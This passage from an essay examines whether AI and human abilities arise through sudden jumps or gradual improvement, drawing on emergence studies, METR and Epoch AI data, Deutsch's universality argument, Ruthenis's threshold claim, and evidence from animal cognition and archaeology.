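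This can make a gradual change look abrupt. If the chance of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four successive model sizes, a developer who trains one model of each size might well see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average result and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

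The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on its worst digit, so the models did differ in whether they had learned a general method. Learning one also required a minimum size. No single-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and the successful group appeared abruptly once models had three layers. But most runs failed until the models were larger still, so a single run at each size would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

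A test on real language models gave a similar result. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, in 80 different random ways and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With 10 per cent of MMLU questions in the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. The lower group scored nearly zero, well below the 25 per cent that guessing would give, because its models could not answer in the required format. The groups therefore differed mainly in a narrow skill, giving a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. The runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around chance or better.

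Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied how such differences arise during training. They examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, another open family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but every model with at least 160 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the time varied from run to run.

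In each run, the probability of the right answer rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model, as in the small networks of the previous section. At the same time, several attention heads began attending to the relevant earlier tokens. Copying the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the version saved just before the rise produced most of the improvement. This suggests a reason why an ability can seem to appear at a certain model size. If training always stops after the same number of steps, a larger model is more likely to have learned the necessary patterns by then.

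### How common jumps are

Most examples in this debate were noticed because they were striking. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) classified all 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on 18 of them (39 per cent). The other 28 were irregular, but only some of these showed the breakthrough that would suggest emergence. On others, performance got worse, rose and fell, was too noisy to interpret, or showed no trend.

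The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, performance moved up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another that used more answer options and somewhat different models. A jump in one graph is therefore weak evidence that the ability itself improved suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a reported jump persists across changes in the metric, the selection of questions and the prompt, and whether researchers can identify a mechanism for it.

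*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The review says it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism.

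### Small errors on long tasks

The formula for perfect answers can also be turned around to ask how long a task a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon $H$ as the number of steps at which the chance of having made no mistake falls to one half. With a constant accuracy $p$ per step,

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

An accuracy of 90 per cent per step gives a horizon of about 7 steps, 99 per cent gives 69, and 99.9 per cent gives 693. The last improvement would look negligible on a test of single steps, where it raises the score by less than one point, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

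The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it receives a word and must add that word's number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the main test, which had 32 billion parameters, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs.

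The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, so they did worse than a constant error rate would predict. This was partly because they were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier mistakes were still in the text. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, did not. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions in a single turn. R1, the thinking version of the same model, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A change in how a model works can extend its horizon far more than a modest increase in accuracy would suggest.

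### The record since GPT-4

Another way to test the jump idea is to check whether successive generations of the best models improve in leaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can use it to compare models released years apart, even when the older benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish the newer models.

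In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models since GPT-4 (March 2023), the two largest increases came with OpenAI's first reasoning models. The record rose from 130.0 to 135.9 with o1-preview in September 2024, and from 136.6 to 142.7 with o1 in December. Epoch AI gives 90 per cent confidence intervals of 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini, the previous record holder. These intervals do not overlap, so the second increase was probably real, though its size is uncertain. The next two record holders in 2025 added only about 2 points each.

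How large these steps were depends on the comparison. Together they make up about 12 of the roughly 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that the best models were gaining about 8 points a year before April 2024, and at that rate each step equals about nine months of progress. In its study of other technologies, AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress.

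The more lasting change was in the pace of progress. One of Epoch's analyses finds that the pace nearly doubled, to about 15 points a year, from April 2024. In the other, the record has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The lead also changes more often than when GPT-4 held it for about a year. In the period covered by The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Many small improvements by competing developers would be expected to produce this pattern.

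METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by estimating the length of task they can complete half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software.

| Model | Release | METR's 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
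| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over the whole period since 2019. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated the value for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, only as "at least 16 hours", so the series could not show a jump beyond that point.

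Within those limits, the horizon has grown rapidly and its growth has sped up, without an isolated leap. The trend is smooth even though each task in the series is all-or-nothing, because METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete rather than how often it completes one particular task.

### Smooth averages and steep single tasks

An average score can rise smoothly even when models improve suddenly on every task. For example, an index might average 100 tasks, with models jumping from 0 to 100 per cent on each task at a different time. If these jumps are evenly spread over four years, the average rises by about 2 points a month, so the individual jumps are not visible in it.

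A smooth training loss curve can also hide breakthroughs. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training. In both arithmetic and English, they found frequent breakthroughs on particular groups that were not visible in the overall curve.

Scores on real benchmarks rise with general capability in a pattern between a straight line and a sudden jump. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark in its index, relating a model's general capability to its expected score. Some curves are shallow and others steep, so the same gain of a few points in general capability can barely change the score on one benchmark and raise the score on another from near zero to near the maximum.

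METR's series allows a rough calculation of how fast this can happen. Suppose that a model's mistakes come at a constant rate over the length of a task, and that its horizon doubles every three months. Its chance of completing one particular four-hour task then changes as follows:

| Time | Horizon | Chance of completing the four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| 3 months | 1 hour | 6% |
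| 6 months | 2 hours | 25% |
| 9 months | 4 hours | 50% |
| 12 months | 8 hours | 71% |

A user who needs only this task done would see the system go from nearly useless to fairly good within a year, although the horizon grew at the same rate throughout.

Scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 jumped in 2026. The benchmark is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests models with a standard "harness", the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle. With this harness, the best score was 0.50 per cent in March (Claude Opus 4.6), 30.16 per cent in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7 per cent in September (GPT-6 Astra). At its usual rate, Epoch's index would have risen by about 7 points over the same six months.

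The rise looks less abrupt when expressed as odds. Odds of 1 to 199 in March became about 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, multiplying by roughly two to three every month. Three scores are too few to establish a pattern, but these are broadly consistent with a fairly steady improvement passing through the steep part of an S-shaped curve. The surrounding software also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day on another of ARC Prize's harnesses, which uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context, and the 37-point difference comes entirely from the harness.

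These results also show how uneven the models' abilities are. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of METR's software tasks that take skilled people 12 hours, but it failed almost all of a set of puzzles that people can solve without special training. The index summarizes such a model's general level in one number, which is a poor guide to how the model will do on a task that nobody has tested.

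### What systems short of universality are worth

Some versions of the jump idea, such as the "sudden emergence" hypothesis, imply that systems short of universality are nearly useless.

A 50 per cent chance of success is not worth much on tasks where nobody can check the result and every mistake has serious consequences. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate and completes 12-hour tasks with 50 per cent reliability, it can reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

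People can often check a result much faster than they could produce it. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking the system's attempt takes five minutes. Using the system saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in 12, since five minutes is a twelfth of an hour. If checking takes 45 minutes, the system has to succeed more than three times in four. Each task has its own threshold of usefulness, and models pass more of these thresholds as they improve. Models may become useful for any one task quickly, but there is no reason to expect them to become useful for every task at the same time.

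Language models undermine the claim that a system must become universal before it is useful, whether or not they count as universal themselves. A defender of the jump idea could reply that they are not a fair test, because a transformer that writes a chain of thought and has unlimited memory is already universal as a computer. That would explain why such a system can be useful, but most of the improvement since GPT-4 would then have come after the jump, at a measurable and fairly steady pace. If language models instead lack the kind of universality that matters, as Deutsch would hold, then systems without it can already do many hours of skilled work.

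## Human minds and the idea of a general-intelligence threshold

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. He thinks language models lack the ability to explain. Human minds are the only learners that he believes have made a jump to universality, so the claim that learners can make one rests mostly on them.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

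Deutsch lays out his reasoning in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. The brain is a universal computer, so only its speed and memory limit the programs it can run.
2. People can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. No special organ could give another being thoughts that people can never have. If a person lacked the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight, an artificial device could work out which signals and chemicals that part would have sent to the rest of the brain, and send them instead.
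4. Nothing that another being could understand is therefore beyond people.

Deutsch is arguing against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it. If no amount of computing could remove it, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers equivalent to belief in the supernatural.

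The first three steps are about computing, but the conclusion is about understanding, and universal hardware does not guarantee understanding. With enough paper and time, a person could work through every step of an alien's thinking by hand without understanding what it was about.

Deutsch's remarks about apes illustrate how much understanding depends on the program a brain runs. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could transfer a human mind into its brain. The altered ape could understand quantum theory, but apes would still not be universal explainers, because somebody else would have to install the program. Similarly, even if engineers could extend a human brain until it understood some difficult idea, that would not show that people can reach the idea from where they are now.

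Deutsch therefore also needs to claim that the program people already have can arrive at any explanation through its own guesses and criticism. He told Patel that his theory is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. He defends it by arguing that each proposed limit on understanding is a bad explanation, because nobody says why the limit should exist. This is a fair criticism of Rees, but the lack of a good argument for a limit is only weak evidence that no limit exists.

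At one point Deutsch himself separates explaining from computing. If the laws of physics included a function that no computer could evaluate, he says, people could still write it as $f(x)$ and understand its properties, although they could make fewer predictions. That seems right, but it means that the universality of computers cannot establish that explainers are universal.

Patel asked how the theory fits with differences between people. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in a national literacy survey could not do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that a problem this common cannot be a hardware defect. He said these people could learn quantum computing if they wanted to, but might first have to absorb much of the culture around it. Patel then cited a correlation of 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart, and Deutsch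 suggested that an unmeasured trait might lead parents to treat such twins alike. These answers are consistent with his theory, but they make it hard to test, because he can explain almost any failure to learn by a person's ideas or wishes.

### Animals and bounded creativity

If the ability to explain cannot exist in part, animals should have none of it. Patel suggested cats as a counterexample. A cat may open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping onto the handle, without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to make a guess and then test it. If cats have a bounded form of creativity, he argued, people might have one too.

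Deutsch replied that an animal can do something new without being creative. A wolf chasing a rabbit runs through a pattern of trees that no wolf has seen before, but its genes supply a program that takes in the scene and produces a suitable path. Another wolf with that program would do the same thing. He thinks a cat's program for jumping onto branches could also get it onto a door handle. Telling a scary story about a wolf takes far less sophisticated programming, yet it is creative and no animal can do it. A dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, he says, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to escape.

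Research on animals supports some of this. In 2002, Alex Weir and colleagues reported that Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This apparent invention may have been natural behavior for the species, since Christian Rutz and colleagues found in 2016 that wild-caught New Caledonian crows bend plant stems when making tools.

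Dogs, however, seem more flexible than Deutsch allows. Péter Pongrácz and colleagues reported in 2001 that dogs could learn to walk around a V-shaped fence to reach food or a toy, which meant moving away from the reward first. They learned faster after watching a person do it.

Some animals can also learn by copying behavior they could not invent. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues described a puzzle box that bumblebees could open only in two steps, with no reward for the first. No bee worked it out alone, even with up to 24 days of access. The researchers trained a few bees by temporarily rewarding the first step, and some other bees learned the whole sequence from them. Copying a behavior is different from explaining it, and the ability to copy may be innate. But two bees with the same genes could behave differently depending on their companions, so the contrast between a fixed genetic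 program and full creativity omits an intermediate case.

### Hall's question about learning

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether learning has an equivalent of computational universality. He defined this equivalent as a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. This is more demanding than human-level intelligence, since an AI as capable as a person might be able to build another like itself but nothing better. Running a human-level program 1,000 times faster could let it read a book in a second, but would not remove any limit on what it could learn.

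Hall collected arguments on both sides:

| Subject | Argument | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | All animals' learning has a ceiling, and people also learn in fixed phases | Against |
| AI research | Programs that learned from experience could not go beyond a preset area | Against |
| Built-in assumptions | Fast learning needs strong assumptions, which restrict what a learner can learn | Against |
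| Solomonoff induction | Nothing seems to stop computers from approximating it ever more closely | For |
| Reproduction | No factory can copy itself, but living cells can | For |
| Evolution | It kept producing more complex life instead of stopping at single cells | For |
| Personal experience | People cannot picture four-dimensional objects but can learn to reason about them | For |
| Human uniqueness | People and chimpanzees have similar genes but vastly different achievements | For |
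| Science | Individuals get stuck in their assumptions, but the scientific community keeps learning | For |

The argument from Solomonoff induction gives weaker support for a general-intelligence threshold than it appears to. No computable predictor is universal, and a program that rewrites itself is still a computable predictor, so better approximations to Solomonoff induction never reach a threshold above which learning has no limit.

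Hall finds the argument from science the most compelling. Researchers' assumptions often prevent them from seeing a solution, but a community can try many assumptions and keep those that work. He concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it. But a few centuries of progress cannot show that there is no limit.

Hall's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with a jump inside the individual brain. He thinks the average person may be just below the threshold, partly because only about 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. If universality belongs to the community, it depends on writing, printing and the habit of open criticism, which people developed over thousands of years. Hall infers that AI systems could improve themselves without limit only once there was a community of them at the level of research scientists. He therefore expects any rapid self-improvement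 to come more slowly than some other writers feared.

### Ruthenis's binary threshold

Thane Ruthenis made a stronger claim in the LessWrong post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or does not, "with nothing in-between", and that systems without it cannot do truly transformative work.

The argument starts from an analogy with Turing-completeness, which is also all-or-nothing and takes little to achieve. Ruthenis proposes that the equivalent for minds is the ability to form and use any kind of abstraction. People can treat a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. A market follows different rules from a single trader, so anyone thinking about markets must learn new rules. Every mind is smaller than the world around it and has to simplify, but it cannot know in advance which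 abstractions it will need. Ruthenis infers that a general mind must be able to handle them all.

This inference is too strong, because the need to simplify explains why generality is useful but not why it should be all-or-nothing. A mind that could handle most of the abstractions it was likely to meet would do well in many environments, and one that could handle more would do better.

In the comments, Ruthenis distinguished general intelligence from Turing-completeness. A general mind needs both a way to model any system and a way to plan with any such model. Suppose a person has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules, and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. The person can work out from the rules, without practice, that the centre square is valuable. In Ruthenis's view, an animal learns about a new fruit by eating it, and forms its concept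 of the fruit and its reaction to the fruit together.

Ruthenis also allows for a delay before a new general mechanism has much effect. At first, the mechanism may have little computing power, instincts may often override it, and the rest of the mind may not have learned to use it. Ruthenis notes that modern humans spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before building civilisations. A "weak" general intelligence could therefore behave much like a system that is not general.

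This makes the theory difficult to test on AI. Ruthenis gives a language model the line "vulpnftj = -1" and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has probably never seen that variable name. Ruthenis suggests that it fills in the blanks in a stored procedure for arithmetic, and that language models do everything this way, with more abstract procedures for more abstract tasks. If so, success on a new task is weak evidence of general intelligence, because the task may be close to familiar ones. Inventing a new field of science would be convincing evidence, but most people could not do that either. Ruthenis judged that the models of early 2023 were not generally intelligent, but admitted to some doubt because of their outputs.

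### Replies to Ruthenis

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that universality is binary, but he did not agree that general intelligence is binary too. He expects the underlying properties of AI systems, such as the complexity and generality of the rules they learn, to improve fairly continuously. A system becomes universal when these properties pass some threshold, but its abilities need not change dramatically at that point. He thought it plausible that the language models of the time were already capable of universality.

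Another comment on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares generality to the sum of a geometric series:

$$a + ar + ar^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

The sum is $2a$ when $r$ is 0.5, $5a$ when it is 0.8 and $10a$ when it is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when $r$ reaches 1. One could think of $r$ as the average number of further ideas that each new idea leads to. Every chain of ideas eventually dies out if $r$ is below 1, but it can continue forever if $r$ is 1 or more. The threshold is sharp, but equal increases in $r$ bring larger and larger gains well before $r$ reaches it.

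Ruthenis replied to Shah that a system past the threshold would improve differently, because it could build new abstractions on top of its earlier ones without waiting for experiments or further training. Shah accepted that this could create a new feedback loop, but noted that others would already exist, such as AI systems helping researchers build better AI systems. He saw no clear reason to expect the new loop to be much more powerful. Ruthenis answered that existing data may already contain enough information for many discoveries, in which case thinking alone would be faster than doing more experiments. Whether that is true probably depends on the field, since mathematics requires no experiments but fields such as medicine usually do.

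A commenter called cfoster0 raised the more basic objection that computers became Turing-complete decades ago without becoming intelligent. Programmers have also combined them with general planning methods, such as approximations of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. These approximations have improved results much less than other advances have. In cfoster0's view, general-purpose methods are simple and inefficient, and most of the work is accumulating specific knowledge for them to use.

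On this account, animals may have much the same learning methods as people. Humans differ in having language and culture, which let each generation build on the last, so that knowledge accumulated gradually. Ruthenis replied that a species cannot have language and culture in the relevant sense without the binary property. According to cfoster0, language and culture are enough to explain the difference without a further property.

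Ruthenis also argues that if people were not general, they would constantly meet things they could not understand, such as octopuses carrying out successful plans that made no sense to any human. But people might not recognise such a plan as a plan. Hall mentions a similar problem with introspection, since consciousness may seem to cover everything only because people are not conscious of what it leaves out.

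There are also more direct reasons to doubt that human generality is complete. One comment on the post observes that conscious thought, the most flexible kind, can reliably follow a program for only tens of steps. Another accepts that there is a threshold but puts humans barely above it, because educating an aeronautical engineer takes many years.

### One mutation or many

The debate between Ruthenis and cfoster0 turns partly on how language began. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue in *Why Only Us* (2016) that its central mechanism appeared in a single step. They call this mechanism Merge. It takes two items and combines them into a new one, which it can then combine with something else:

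- {read, books}
- {will, {read, books}}
- {students, {will, {read, books}}}

Because Merge can work on its own output, it places no limit on the length of a sentence. Berwick and Chomsky argue that there is no such thing as half of Merge, so a small change to the brain must have introduced it all at once, between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. They believe Merge first helped individuals to think and only later became useful for communication.

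If they are right, this is a jump of the kind Deutsch describes, but not a jump to universality. Nested phrases need only a single stack, and linguists generally believe that human grammars need slightly more than that but far less than a Turing machine. People also struggle with even a few levels of nesting, as in "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped". A mind that can build sentences of any length cannot necessarily explain everything.

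Bart de Boer, Bill Thompson, Andrea Ravignani and Cedric Boeckx tested the evolutionary side of the argument in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020). They calculated how likely mutations with benefits of different sizes are to occur and then spread to a whole population. A mutation with a large benefit is more likely to spread once it occurs, but such mutations are much rarer. They found that the most likely route to a large advantage is a moderate number of mutations with moderate benefits.

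A simplified example shows why. Suppose that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 per cent, and that a mutation's chance of spreading is about twice its benefit:

| Benefit | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.0045% | 20% | 0.0009% |

The smaller step is about 800 times as likely to occur and spread. Even if a species needs ten of them in a row, it will on average complete them about 80 times faster than it would make the single large step.

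De Boer and colleagues conclude that evolutionary reasoning gives no independent support to the single-step theory. They do not rule out a single mutation, since unlikely things do happen in evolution. The remaining support for the theory is Berwick and Chomsky's argument that Merge has no parts. Pedro Tiago Martins and Boeckx objected in 2019 that an operation can be simple to define and still depend on several brain mechanisms with separate histories. Both sides could be partly right, because the last part to arrive can have a very large effect even if the others accumulated slowly, as with logic gates.

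### Recursion in other animals

If Merge or something like it is all-or-nothing and uniquely human, other animals should not be able to learn nested structures. In 2006, Timothy Gentner and colleagues trained starlings to recognise sequences of rattles followed by the same number of warbles. The birds needed thousands of trials, and critics pointed out that they could have succeeded by counting, without understanding nesting.

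In 2020, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues used a harder test, in which they trained people and monkeys to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, such as ( [ ] ), then gave them new combinations. American adults, children aged three to five and adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia applied the nested pattern without further help. The monkeys did so only after additional training. In 2022, Diana Liao and colleagues reported that two crows did about as well as the children, without the extra training the monkeys had needed.

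Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot argued in 2023 that simple associations between the symbols could explain the crows' success. This type of experiment may never show whether an animal has a general rule, because even a finite automaton can handle nesting up to a fixed depth. Researchers would have to test much deeper nesting, where people fail too. The results so far suggest that species differ in how readily they learn nested patterns, but they do not establish that only humans can learn them.

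Animals' natural communication also has more structure than researchers once thought. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls in several ways, including some in which one call changes the meaning of the other. The combinations are very short, and nothing suggests that bonobos can extend them indefinitely. But they make bonobo communication more than a list of fixed signals, just as Egyptian writing was more than a list of word signs.

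### The archaeological record

Hall's argument from human uniqueness relies on a contrast between modern humans and Neanderthals, whose technology he describes as essentially unchanged for 100,000 years. He suggests that Neanderthals had specialised mental organs while modern humans had a general-purpose one. He noted that some of his information was already out of date. Archaeologists have since dated rings of broken stalagmites, which Neanderthals built deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France, to about 176,000 years ago. Geneticists have also found that Neanderthals interbred with modern humans. A sharp mental boundary between the two groups now looks less likely than it did in 2007.

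Many archaeologists once believed that modern behaviour appeared suddenly, about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged this in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), arguing that the supposed revolution reflected how much more digging archaeologists had done in Europe than in Africa. Later finds in Africa have strengthened their case:

| Find | Approximate age |
|---|---|
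| Pigments and stone carried over long distances, Olorgesailie, Kenya | 300,000 years |
| Shell beads, Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | 142,000 years or more |
| Drawing in ochre, Blombos Cave, South Africa | 73,000 years |

These behaviours appeared at different times and in different places, and sometimes vanished again. In their 2023 review, *The Revolution That Still Isn't*, Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will likewise found no single point at which humans became behaviourally modern.

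Stone tools provide a longer record. In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make tools from the past 3.3 million years. The number rose only slightly for most of that time, then rapidly from about 600,000 years ago. They think this is when people began to depend on knowledge accumulated over generations. The change looks like a threshold, but it came long before *Homo sapiens* and well before Berwick and Chomsky's date for Merge.

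None of this rules out a sudden change in the brain. Tools and beads show what people did, which depended on population size and how often groups met as well as on the brain. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued in 2025 that the capacity for language must be at least 135,000 years old, because all human populations have it and they began to separate around then. This argument gives a minimum age but does not show how quickly the capacity evolved.

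Ruthenis's delay between mechanism and capability would also explain a gradual archaeological record. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch similarly suggests that for most of prehistory people used their creativity to copy existing customs accurately, so it produced almost no visible innovation. But if creativity could leave so little trace for so long, archaeology cannot show that it arrived all at once or together with consciousness, as Deutsch assumes when he sets aside intermediate levels of universality.
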